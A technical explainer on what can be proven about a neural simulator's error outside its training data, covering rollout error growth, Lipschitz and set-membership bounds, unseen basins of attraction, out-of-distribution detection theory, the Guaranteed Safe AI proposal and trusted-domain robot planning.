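# What can be proven about a neural simulator's error outside its training data

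## What a bound on a simulator's error says, and what counts as outside the data

A neural simulator, or learned dynamics model, is a neural network that predicts a system's next state from its current state and, if there is an agent, the agent's action. The system may be a robot arm, the air around a wing, the global atmosphere or the view from a car's camera. Engineers train the network on recorded or computed transitions, then run it in place of the real system or a slower conventional solver. The network is usually called a world model when an agent plans with it or developers test the agent inside it.

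Measuring the network's error on fresh examples from the same source as the training data is straightforward. Proving how large the error can become in situations the data did not cover is much harder. Such a proof needs an assumption about the system, a computation over the network's weights, governing equations to check a prediction against, or a set of held-out errors. Without any of these, the error can only be measured.

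Several groups want a proven limit on a simulator's error outside its training data. In robotics, *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) trains controllers directly on a learned model's predictions, so flaws in the model can pass into the controllers, including one that makes a real four-legged robot walk on two legs. Developers who test a driving policy in a learned simulator need to know whether a pass there predicts how the policy will perform on the road. In engineering, *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Machine Learning-Augmented Hybrid Simulation* (Zhao and Li, 2024) studies fluid solvers in which a network replaces the computationally intensive pressure calculation. Weather forecasters have the same problem with storms more extreme than any in the record. In AI safety, the argument for the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal depends entirely on a world model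 with quantified errors.

### One-step error and rollout error

The true dynamics f map a state s and an action a to the next state f(s, a), which the learned model f̂ predicts as f̂(s, a). The model's one-step error at (s, a) is the distance between the two, ‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖. In a rollout, the model predicts several steps ahead by using each predicted state as the input to the next step, so ŝ₁ = f̂(s₀, a₀), ŝ₂ = f̂(ŝ₁, a₁), and so on. The rollout error after T steps, e_T, is the distance between ŝ_T and the state s_T that the real system reaches under the same actions.

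A pendulum on a one-metre rod is a small example. Its state is the angle θ from hanging and the angular velocity, and its action is a torque at the pivot. Gravity contributes −9.81 sin θ to the angular acceleration. Suppose the training data contain only swings within 0.5 radians of hanging, and the network has learned the straight line −9.81 θ, which fits those swings nearly as well as the sine. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the one-step error in angular velocity is then at most 0.002 radians per second inside the data. For an upright pendulum, the error is 0.31 radians per second, about 150 times as much, because the line predicts a large angular acceleration where gravity exerts no torque.

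A video model is the same kind of simulator as the pendulum model, but its state is far larger. It predicts the next camera frame from recent frames and a motor command. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and developers measure the error either on those numbers or on features that an image encoder extracts from them. Video adds two difficulties that the pendulum does not have. A frame shows only part of the physical state, so several different next frames can be correct. A small distance between frames can also hide a serious mistake. If the prediction leaves out a child at the roadside, only a few pixels change.

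### Four meanings of "outside the data"

The support of a distribution is the set of cases it can produce (formally, the smallest closed set with probability one). In the mildest kind of shift, the support stays the same and only the proportions change. For example, upright states may make up 2 per cent of a pendulum data set but 90 per cent of the states visited by the controller that uses the model. Total variation distance measures such a change as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1, and here it is at least 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88.

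Reweighting the training examples cannot produce states outside their support. The pendulum model that has seen only small swings meets such a state at the top, as does a video model when it meets an object absent from every training clip. Total variation is of little help here. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that it equals 1 whenever two supports do not overlap, regardless of the distance between them. Both reweighting and new states are forms of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the law f stays the same.

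In a mechanism change, f itself differs. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) defines this case, for agents that see through a camera, as one where the states, actions, observations and task stay fixed and only the transition law differs between training and testing. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with simulated walking robots, in which body mass or ground friction is multiplied by a factor. The factor is 0.66 to 1.52 for the central range of tasks, and 0.44 to 0.53 or 1.95 to 2.25 for the test outside it. Each state and action may resemble the training data and still have a new outcome. If the model receives the mass as an input, the problem is again one of inputs beyond the support. If it does not, and nothing else in its input reveals the mass, it makes the same prediction for a light robot and a heavy one.

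Finally, a user may run the model for more steps than its training clips contain. For example, a network trained on ten-step clips may have to produce a thousand steps, from an ordinary starting state and under unchanged physics.

Researchers often call all of this distribution shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy reaching states with little training data does not show that the dynamics changed, and that robustness to one change does not establish robustness to another. None of the studies they selected tested a changed observation process, such as a moved camera. For an image model, such a change can put every frame outside the training data even if the physics is unchanged. The kind of shift can also affect the size of the error. In *Do Physics Foundation Models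 Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), a shift in the scale of the dynamics multiplied the error by a median of 1.9 relative to conditions seen in training, and a shift in the initial conditions by 1.3.

### How a rollout or a planner leaves the data

A simulator can leave its training data even if the system it simulates hasn't changed, because from the second step of a rollout onward, its input is a state it produced itself. Zhao and Li split the error added at each step into the error the network would make at the true state and the error that comes from evaluating it at the simulated state instead. The second part can accumulate exponentially until the simulation enters regimes with no data, where the network is even less accurate and pushes the simulation further from the data.

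*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows the effect in a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at targets. The model predicts each pixel from the 7-by-5-pixel patch around it, which is too small to include both the top of a target and the bullet arriving underneath. After a few steps, the model generates half-formed explosions that the game can never display. Such an image has no true next frame, so even the one-step error there needs a new definition. To provide one, Talvitie runs the game alongside the model and compares their next frames. Larger video generators also drift, and according to the survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several countermeasures help but none eliminates the problem.

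A planner can also push a simulator outside its training data. It searches for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal, so a candidate can score well because it is good or because the model's prediction is wrong. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how optimising through the model produces action sequences unlike any in training and pushes predictions into regions that the training data rarely or never covered. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by carrying out the current plan after every round of the search. With the released image-based model DINO-WM, on a task of steering through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling.

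Some position labels in that task's training data disagree with the frames, and the bad plans rely on these errors. But the pattern also appears elsewhere. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved; in the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. The obvious filters do not catch these failures. A score based on distance to the nearest training example distinguished failing plans from successful ones no better than chance. Restricting every action to its training range still left a failure rate of 16 per cent on a cube-moving task, where the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

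The states where a guarantee must hold depend on the model and on whoever is searching it, so a test set fixed in advance does not represent them.

### The forms a guarantee can take

Two statements that both read "the error is at most 0.001" can differ greatly in strength, depending on what they range over.

| Form | Statement | What it ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | ‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖ ≤ ε | Every state and action in a stated region |
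| Average | The mean error under a distribution Q is at most ε | Q as a whole, with no promise for any single case |
| High probability | A stated bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ | Random draws of the training data, of the new case, or of both |
| Single prediction | The error of this output is at most B, a number computed for this input and output | This one prediction, for every true system that meets the stated assumptions |

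An average error of 0.001 can mean an error of 1 in one case out of a thousand and none in the rest. A bound on the average may be good enough for a forecaster who issues thousands of routine predictions, but it gives little protection when a planner uses the simulator, because the planner may select exactly the case with the large error. A worst-case bound does protect against this, provided that the planner and the rollout both stay inside the region the bound covers.

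High-probability bounds need the closest reading because the probability can refer to different things. A 95 per cent bound can hold for every state in a region unless the training sample was one of the unlucky 5 per cent. In conformal prediction, which sizes prediction sets from errors on held-out data, the 5 per cent can instead be new cases that fall outside their sets, and those misses can all cluster in one kind of state. A bound for a single prediction avoids averaging, but the user learns its size only after running the model, and it may be too large to be useful.

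### How one-step errors grow

Suppose the one-step error is at most ε, and the true dynamics have Lipschitz constant L. This means that, under the same action, one step of the real system stretches the distance between two states by a factor of at most L. To bound the rollout error, compare the predicted state f̂(ŝ_t, a_t) with the true one f(s_t, a_t) by way of an intermediate point, f(ŝ_t, a_t), which is where the real system would go from the simulated state. The triangle inequality gives

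e_{t+1} ≤ ‖f̂(ŝ_t, a_t) − f(ŝ_t, a_t)‖ + ‖f(ŝ_t, a_t) − f(s_t, a_t)‖ ≤ ε + L·e_t.

The model adds a new error of at most ε, and the system stretches the old one by at most L. Starting from e₀ = 0 and applying this T times gives

e_T ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply Tε when L = 1.

With ε = 0.001 and L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.01, however long the rollout, because the system shrinks earlier errors at every step. With the same ε and L = 1, it is 0.05 after 50 steps and 0.1 after 100. With L = 1.1, it is about 1.16 after 50 steps and about 138 after 100. For a pendulum's angle, this last bound becomes vacuous (true but uninformative) at step 61, when it passes π, because two angles are never more than π apart. A model ten times as accurate would reach the same bound only about 24 steps later. *SJEPA* (2026) adds a term L^T·e₀ for an error e₀ in the starting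 state. With L = 1.1, a starting measurement error of 0.01 adds about 1.17 to the bound after 50 steps, even if the model is perfect.

The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. If the true system multiplies a number by 1.1 and the model does the same but adds 0.001, the error equals the bound. Asadi and colleagues proved a version for systems with random outcomes and found that it is also tight for linear deterministic models.

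The derivation needs ε to bound the one-step error at every pair (ŝ_t, a_t) that the rollout visits. Once the rollout has left the data, a value of ε measured on a test set does not bound the error there. *ATLAS* (2026) proves a version that uses f̂(s_t, a_t) as the intermediate point instead. In that version ε need hold only along the true trajectory, and L is the constant of the learned model, which can at least be inspected. But under a new plan the true trajectory may also pass through states that nobody recorded. Either way, someone has to supply ε where there are no data, for instance by assuming a limit on how fast the error can vary between neighbouring states.

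L is also pessimistic because it is the largest stretch anywhere in the region. The Lyapunov exponent describes the typical case. It is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate, if positive, or converge, if negative. It cannot exceed the logarithm of L and may be far lower. For example, a pendulum with friction and no motor stretches small differences near the top but still settles at the bottom, so its exponent is negative even though L is above 1. A chaotic system has a positive exponent, so small differences do grow exponentially on average. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) calls L > 1 the norm for chaotic systems and for robots handling objects. It proposes predicting the state many steps ahead in a single pass. This removes the repeated stretching, but the network must learn a more complicated map, whose error may grow with the horizon.

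### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the programme that requires the strictest bounds of this kind. It has three components: a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in all possible worlds. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and formally verified abstractions of physical law are at level 4.

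They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. This ε is a probability, whereas the ε in the rollout formula is a distance. A network that outputs real numbers is almost never exactly right, so "wrong" has to mean off by more than some tolerance, and errors within that tolerance still grow by the factor L. The example also doesn't show how to obtain a value for ε.

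The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this agenda since 2024 under the name Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it was dropping a planned machine-learning team because frontier models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. The £18 million for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a second funding call for applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the first priority, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

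In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, the new director, Ammann, expects the programme to finish at the end of 2027. The planned uses for its tools, once they mature, include energy, transport, medical devices, and climate and weather modelling. Ammann suggests that for scientific models such as climate and weather models, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a weaker requirement than a bound on the difference between a prediction and what happens.

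## Why observations alone cannot bound the error elsewhere

Recorded transitions alone cannot establish the ε in the rollout formula at states with no data nearby, no matter how many transitions are recorded or how well the network fits them. The proof takes a few lines and applies to any type of network.

### Two systems that agree on the data

Let f and g be two systems that produce the same next state for every recorded state and action. Let x be a state and action outside the data, where their next states lie a distance A apart. The two systems yield identical data, so the same training procedure produces the same network for both. Call that network's prediction at x p. By the triangle inequality,

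A = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖p − f(x)‖ + ‖p − g(x)‖,

so at least one of the two errors is A/2 or more. If training involves random choices, the same inequality holds for the average errors. The safest prediction is the midpoint, which errs by exactly A/2 on both systems.

Suppose one pendulum swings freely and another has a spring that touches the rod only beyond 2 radians. When the rod is upright, the spring adds 20 radians per second squared to the angular acceleration. The two pendulums move identically in swings within 0.5 radians. But over a step of 0.01 seconds from upright, their angular velocities come to differ by 0.2 radians per second, so any model trained on small swings errs by at least 0.1 radians per second on one of them. A stiffer spring can make this minimum error arbitrarily large, and recording more small swings or training a larger network would not reduce it.

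Without further assumptions, the range of possible outputs gives the only bound on a simulator's error outside its training data. For example, if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey frame is off by at most 0.5 on each pixel, and no video model is guaranteed to have a smaller maximum error there.

An added assumption or a new kind of evidence helps by blocking a particular step of the argument.

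| What is added | Step it blocks |
|---|---|
| A numerical limit on how fast the system varies between neighbouring states | A can no longer be arbitrarily large. If f and g both have Lipschitz constant L and agree at a recorded point a distance d from x, then A ≤ 2Ld. |
| Equations of known form, a symmetry or a conservation law | The second system may not exist, because every system that has this structure and fits the data gives the same answer at x. |
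| Complete governing equations to check a prediction against | The equations exclude g, and the residual gives evidence about the error at x without any data from there. |
| A limit on the shift between training and use | f and g may still differ at x, but the simulator meets such cases too rarely to raise the average error by much. |
| Held-out data from the conditions of use | f and g may no longer agree on everything observed. The argument still applies to individual cases that the new data miss. |

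A computer proof about the trained network does not invalidate any of these steps. It can establish the value of p or a range containing it, but it provides no information about f(x) without a description of the true system.

### A theorem about unseen basins of attraction

The spring is an artificial example. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for systems whose own dynamics separate the observed states from the rest. For example, a marble in a bowl with two hollows comes to rest in one or the other, depending on how it starts. Each resting state is an attractor. A system can also settle into a repeating cycle or a chaotic motion, and these are attractors too. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction.

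An undisturbed trajectory never leaves its basin of attraction, so even an endless recording from one basin contains no states from the others. Göring and colleagues treat the basins as separate domains, and they train on some and test on the rest. Their survey of 59 papers on learning dynamical systems from data found only three uses of systems with several attractors.

Mean squared error, the usual training loss, does not suit this test. In a chaotic system, even a perfect model eventually has a large error because tiny errors in the starting state grow. The loss also does not measure long-term behaviour and may not reveal that a model is missing an attractor. Göring and colleagues instead define two errors that compare where trajectories go in the long run.

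The statistical error compares how long the true and the modelled trajectory spend in each part of the state space. For a set U of starting states, it is

E_stat = ∫_U SW₁(μ_x, μ̂_x) dx.

Here μ_x is the distribution of time the true trajectory from x spends in each region, and μ̂_x is the same for the model. The sliced Wasserstein distance SW₁ projects both distributions onto lines in random directions and averages how far probability has to move along each line to turn one projection into the other.

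The topological error is the fraction of starting states from which the model reaches the wrong kind of end state, or the right kind in the wrong place. A starting state counts as correct only if the Lyapunov exponents have the right signs, the largest is within a set tolerance (25 per cent in the experiments), and the model's end state lies close to the true one. If a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin.

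A learning problem is *strictly learnable* if every model in the class that has zero error on the training basins also has zero error on the test basins. In Theorem 4.2, the class is all vector fields with continuous first derivatives. A vector field gives the direction and speed of change at every state. The theorem assumes that the true system has several attractors and is not topologically transitive on the test basins, meaning that they contain two small regions where no trajectory starting in the first ever enters the second. An ordinary basin around a resting point meets this condition, since no trajectory connects two small regions that lie along different trajectories. Under these assumptions, the problem is not strictly learnable, because infinitely many vector fields have zero error on the training basins and an error of at least some ε > 0 on the test basins.

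The proof constructs them from the true vector field f:

1. Choose a small open patch V in a test basin, away from the attractor, and a smaller closed region K inside it.
2. Take a smooth "bump" function Λ that equals 1 on K and 0 everywhere outside V.
3. Choose a vector field s with an attracting resting point somewhere in K, and define g = f + Λ·(s − f).

The system g equals f outside V, so it reproduces every trajectory in the training basins exactly. Inside K, g equals s, and trajectories that start near the new resting point stay there, whereas in the true system they continue to its attractor. The resting point can be placed at infinitely many positions in K, and each gives a different false system.

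Göring and colleagues apply the theorem to neural networks by assuming that the networks can approximate any such vector field, but a network of fixed size can represent only some of them. The theorem also gives no value for ε, and a small patch can make ε small. Requiring continuous derivatives does not prevent the construction, because the bump can still be as steep as needed. Knowing the terms of the equations can prevent it. Göring and colleagues also prove that, with this knowledge, a single trajectory is usually enough to recover the whole system.

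### What trained networks did in the unseen basin

Theorem 4.2 establishes that false models with a perfect fit exist. Whether training finds them is a matter for experiment. Göring and colleagues used the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like the marble with friction:

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³.

The system has two resting points, at x ≈ −3.16 and x ≈ 3.16. Three types of model were each trained 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The first was a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. The second was a neural ODE, in which a network supplies the vector field. The third was a reservoir computer, a large random recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output layer.

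All three types reproduced the training trajectories but failed to generalise to the other basin. For the recurrent network, more data from the same basin made no difference. The models were large enough for the task, since the same architectures learned both resting points when trained on data from both basins. The results were similar for a system with two chaotic attractors.

In a further experiment, Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that had already learned both basins and retrained each 20 times on data from only one. The error on that basin hardly changed, but the error on the other rose about 20-fold. Retraining erased what the networks had learned about the second basin, although nothing in the new data contradicted it.

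The networks' initial weights may be part of the explanation. With the small random weights usual in this field, every untrained recurrent network that Göring and colleagues examined had a single resting point. Larger initial weights produced several attractors but made the networks almost impossible to train. They conclude that trainable networks of this type have a built-in bias toward systems with one attractor.

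They found a stronger effect in the training itself. At the weights of a network that had learned both basins, they measured how the loss curves in each of 504 directions. With data from both basins, it curved upwards in about 172 directions, was flat in 182 and curved downwards in 150. This point is a saddle, so training can move away from it without raising the loss. With data from one basin, only about 103 directions curved upwards and 311 were flat, so the loss constrained the weights in far fewer directions. These averages come from five networks on one small system. They suggest a mechanism but do not prove that other networks must forget in the same way.

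### Whether the worst case is typical

A natural reply is that the false systems in the proof are contrived, and that most networks that fit the data might do well elsewhere. Göring and colleagues give this idea a precise form, the *learnability distribution*. Let Θ₀ be the set of network weights θ that give zero error on the training basins. Then

p(ε | D) = (1/vol Θ₀) ∫_{Θ₀} 1[E_test(θ) = ε] dθ,

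where D is the data and the indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the distribution of test errors among perfect fits picked evenly at random. If all of it lies at zero, the problem is strictly learnable. If 95 per cent lies near zero, a perfect fit is usually a good model even though bad ones exist. Actual training does not pick evenly, because the initial weights and the optimiser favour some perfect fits over others. The 50 trainings per model type sample this skewed version, and for the Duffing oscillator it favoured failure.

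Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, obtained the opposite result on the same oscillator. They trained a reservoir computer of 75 nodes on ten trajectories from one basin, then gave it the first ten observations of each new trajectory and let it predict the rest. Its predictions reached the unseen resting point, and only one of 36 sample predictions from both basins ended at the wrong point. Göring and colleagues had trained their reservoir computers on fewer trajectories and given them only a single starting state. No experiment has shown which of these differences mattered.

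The range of the training data affected how well the model predicted the unseen basin. Norton and colleagues drew the starting positions and velocities from between −10 and 10. At these energies the two basins wind around each other in bands, so a trajectory that ends on the left may first pass through the right. The training data therefore surrounded the unseen basin. When they narrowed the range to between −4 and 4, the model missed the resting point at 3.16 and predicted a false one near 1.11.

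They also tested a pendulum above three magnets, whose basins interleave in a far finer pattern. A reservoir computer with 2,500 nodes, trained on one basin, predicted the correct magnet in about 67 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for guessing the nearest one. For one of the unseen magnets, it predicted that the pendulum would stay in a small orbit forever, but the real pendulum comes to rest.

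These successes are compatible with Theorem 4.2 but do not amount to a guarantee. Suppose we alter the Duffing oscillator only in a patch of the unseen basin that the ten initial observations also miss. The training data, the network and its predictions stay the same, so the predictions are now wrong inside the patch. The learnability distribution has the same limitation. It varies the model while holding the true system fixed, and computing it requires the true behaviour in the test basins. If nearly all perfect fits are right about f, then nearly all of them are wrong about any g that produces the same data but differs from f elsewhere. For the same reason, agreement among 50 independently trained networks is weak evidence that they extrapolate correctly.

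### What a prior over systems could justify

To call the worst case untypical, then, one needs a view about which systems are likely, as well as which networks. A prior supplies it as a probability for each possible system before anyone sees the data. Bayes' rule gives the relative odds of f and g after the data D:

P(f | D) / P(g | D) = [P(f) / P(g)] × [P(D | f) / P(D | g)].

The two systems agree on all the data, so the last factor is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More data of the same kind can rule out systems that disagree with it, but it never changes the odds between two systems that both fit.

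A prior can still be well founded. Suppose a workshop's records show that 1 per cent of its pendulums have the hidden spring. A model that predicts no spring is then off by 0.2 radians per second at the top for 1 per cent of pendulums, so the average error from this cause is 0.002 radians per second. Someone can test this estimate by opening more pendulums. But the average does not bound the error for the pendulum on the bench, and the estimate fails if the workshop changes its design or a customer has picked out the pendulums that behave oddly.

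Most neural simulators have no such records. Their prior is implicit in the architecture and the training method, and nobody chose it to match a population of real systems. Norton and colleagues suggest that reservoir computers extrapolate well because fitting the output layer favours solutions with small weights, which tend to be simple. In the recurrent networks that Göring and colleagues studied, the bias towards simplicity was a bias towards a single attractor, which is wrong for the Duffing oscillator. Simplicity justifies a prediction only if there is separate reason to think that the real system is simple in the same sense as the network. Like a bound on the average error, a prior also gives little protection against a planner that exploits the simulator's errors.

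### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

If the error outside the training data has no bound, a user might settle for a detector that flags when the simulator leaves that data. Training such a detector runs into a similar obstacle. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study a detector trained only on examples from the training distribution and then used on a mixture of examples from that distribution and an unknown outside one, in unknown proportions. They call detection learnable if one algorithm approaches the lowest error rate possible within its class of rules as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of distributions.

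If every pair of training and outside distributions is permitted, detection is not learnable for any class of rules that can answer both "inside" and "outside". This is because both distributions may produce the same input. The best label for that input then depends on the outside distribution, and the training examples contain no information about that distribution.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions do not overlap. It is unlearnable whenever each input is flagged by at least one rule in the class, there is no finite limit on how many inputs a rule may accept, and the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, and networks of fixed size generally have one. For fully connected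 networks and distributions that do not overlap, some network size makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images meet that condition in theory, but there are too many possible images for this to help in practice. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels for each of its 12,288 numbers, has about 10^29,592 possible values. The longer journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the impossibility results to detectors that only rank inputs by how familiar they look. It advises against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

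Detectors often do work in practice, and later theory helps to explain why. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) let the number of examples needed depend on the pair of distributions. Detection is still unlearnable in general, because any finite sample leaves gaps that might belong to the outside distribution. It becomes learnable if the two supports are more than a known distance τ apart. The detector can then safely accept every input within τ of a training example, and the accepted region fills the training distribution's support as examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable if the supports do not overlap and there is a known limit on how sharply either distribution's density varies. Both conditions have to come from outside the training examples, as do the limits that would bound the simulator's error.

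Even an alarm that perfectly detected inputs outside the training data would leave the error on those inputs unbounded, so the user could only stop the rollout or switch to another model. For a simple machine such as a pendulum, an engineer can write down the region the data cover, such as angles below 0.5 radians and a range of speeds, and check each state against it without a learned alarm. The set of frames a camera might record has no such simple description.

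## Bounds from assumed smoothness

A mild assumption about an unrecorded state is that the system behaves there much as it does at similar recorded states. A Lipschitz constant quantifies this by limiting how much the behavior can change with the distance between states, which gives a bound on the simulator's error.

### Error at a distance from the data

Let x stand for a state and action together, and let ε_i be the model's measured error at the recorded pair x_i. Suppose that the error f − f̂, viewed as a function of x, has Lipschitz constant Lₑ on some region. Between two points of the region, the error can then change by at most Lₑ times the distance, so

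‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε_i + Lₑ·‖x − x_i‖.

This inequality holds for every recorded pair in the region, so the best bound comes from the pair that makes the right-hand side smallest. The bound grows in proportion to the distance from the data.

Lₑ is the error's Lipschitz constant, not the system's, so it can be small even for a steep system if the network has learned the system's slopes. At worst, Lₑ is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the system and the network.

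The formula can give too low a bound if Lₑ is calculated only over the range of the training data. Suppose the error of the pendulum model that learned a straight line depends only on the angle. Within 0.5 radians, where its one-step error is at most 0.002 radians per second, Lₑ is 0.012 per radian. The upright position is 2.64 radians from the nearest recorded angle, so the formula gives 0.002 + 0.012 × 2.64 ≈ 0.034. The true error there is 0.31, nine times as large, because the error grows more steeply at larger angles. Over the full circle, Lₑ is 0.196, which gives a valid bound of 0.52.

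An engineer could get the figure 0.196 by knowing that gravity is the only force that depends on the angle, and that its effect changes by at most 9.81 radians per second squared per radian. The recorded swings do not supply it. If a hidden spring twice as stiff as the one in the earlier example were present, the error at the top would be 0.71 and the bound would be false.

Some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant. A ball falling at 3 metres per second that hits the floor just before a time step ends may finish the step moving upwards at nearly the same speed. A ball that starts slightly higher will still be falling when the step ends. Their final velocities differ by almost 6 metres per second, however close their starting heights are.

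### The best worst-case error anyone can guarantee

Control engineers had a sharper version of this bound long before neural simulators became common. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, get around the two-pendulum argument by assuming a limit L on the slope of the unknown function and a limit η on the measurement noise. Given measurements y_i at points x_i, every function that respects both limits lies between two envelopes:

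upper(x) = min_i (y_i + η + L·‖x − x_i‖),

lower(x) = max_i (y_i − η − L·‖x − x_i‖).

Suppose that L = 1 and that two noise-free measurements give f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 0.4.

| x | Lower envelope | Upper envelope | Midpoint | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

Both envelopes have Lipschitz constant 1 and pass through the measurements, so either could be the true system. At x = 3 they are 4 apart. By the two-system argument, any prediction there has an error of at least 2 for one of them, while the midpoint has an error of at most 2. No network or training method can guarantee an error below 2 from these two measurements and this L. Milanese and Novara prove that, in any number of dimensions, the midpoint of the envelopes has the smallest guaranteed error, which is half the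 gap between them.

Beyond the last measurement, half the gap between the upper and lower bounds is L times the distance from that measurement. Between measurements, it can be much smaller. If f(1) had been 1, the function would have had to climb at its maximum slope all the way from 0, and the two bounds would be equal everywhere between the two points.

The method also works on the error f − f̂ of an approximate model f̂, such as a neural network. The envelopes then enclose this error, and adding f̂ gives an interval for f. This improves on the basic bound because the envelopes use the sign of each recorded error as well as its size.

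Milanese and Novara can test a proposed L only by checking whether any function with that slope limit fits the measurements. If one does, they call the assumption validated, but they note that future data may still contradict it. An L of 0.012 would pass this test on the pendulum's recorded swings. They derive L from the steepest slope of a rough model fitted to the data, and this value may again be too low where there are no data.

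### A trusted domain for robot planning

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, built a robot planner around the basic bound. They first discard training pairs with unusually large errors, then draw a ball of radius r around each remaining pair. The union of these balls is the trusted domain D. Its dispersion b is the largest distance from any point of D to the nearest training pair. If ε_max is the largest training error in D, one number bounds the error everywhere in the domain:

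ε = Lₑ·b + ε_max.

In Knuth and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the model is a straight line and D is the interval from −1 to 2. With Lₑ = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and ε_max = 0.1161, the bound is ε = 0.1859. About 0.116 of this is error at the training points, and 0.070 allows for the gaps between them. The example gives no bound at x = 2.5, and they note that Lₑ may be larger outside D.

They estimate Lₑ from samples in four steps:

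1. Draw many pairs of points from D at random. For each pair, divide the change in the model's error by the distance between the points.
2. Record the largest of these slopes, and repeat the procedure with new batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of Lₑ.
4. Add a margin based on the uncertainty of the fit, so that the estimate exceeds the true Lₑ with a chosen probability.

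The method relies on extreme value theory, which describes the distributions that the maxima of very large samples can approach. The chosen probability is therefore exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. Knuth and colleagues reject the estimate if a statistical test finds a poor fit, but passing the test does not prove that the fit is right. For example, if the error has a steep spike that fills one billionth of the domain, a million random samples would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of touching it, and the maxima would look regular without it. Noise in the system also makes the method fail, because two samples with the same input and different outcomes have an infinite slope between them.

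The planner keeps every planned state and action far enough inside D that an error of ε cannot push the robot out. At each step, a controller measures the robot's true state and chooses the action that, according to the model, returns it to the plan. The robot then lands within ε of the planned state every time, so errors do not accumulate and the bound holds for plans of any length. The controller needs at least as many independent controls as the robot has state variables, and Lipschitz constants for two parts of the learned model. If each of the three estimates holds with probability 0.975, the whole guarantee holds with probability about 0.93.

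Knuth and colleagues tested the planner in simulation against one that used the same kind of learned model but ignored the trusted domain.

| System | Runs | Guaranteed ε | Worst deviation from the plan | Worst deviation when the planner ignores D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor with six state variables | 100 | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
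| Seven-joint arm | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The bound held in every run. It was nearly tight for the test system and more than ten times too large for the quadrotor. In another task, the arm had to move from below a table to above it. The largest deviation in 20 runs was 0.107, below the guaranteed maximum of 0.111, and the arm never hit the table.

This result depends on the feedback. When Knuth and colleagues executed the plans for the two-dimensional system without it, the system drifted to the edge of the trusted domain, left it and diverged. Without feedback, the deviation from a plan is the rollout error, because the plan is a rollout of the learned model. This error averaged 12.8, although the one-step error inside D was at most 0.215. A simulator that runs on its own also has no measured states to correct it.

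The data requirement rises steeply with the number of variables. The test system took 9,000 training points and the quadrotor took 9 million. The quadrotor's state and action together have 12 variables, so halving the dispersion takes about 2¹² = 4,096 times as many points. Camera frames have so many variables that collecting enough points is impractical.

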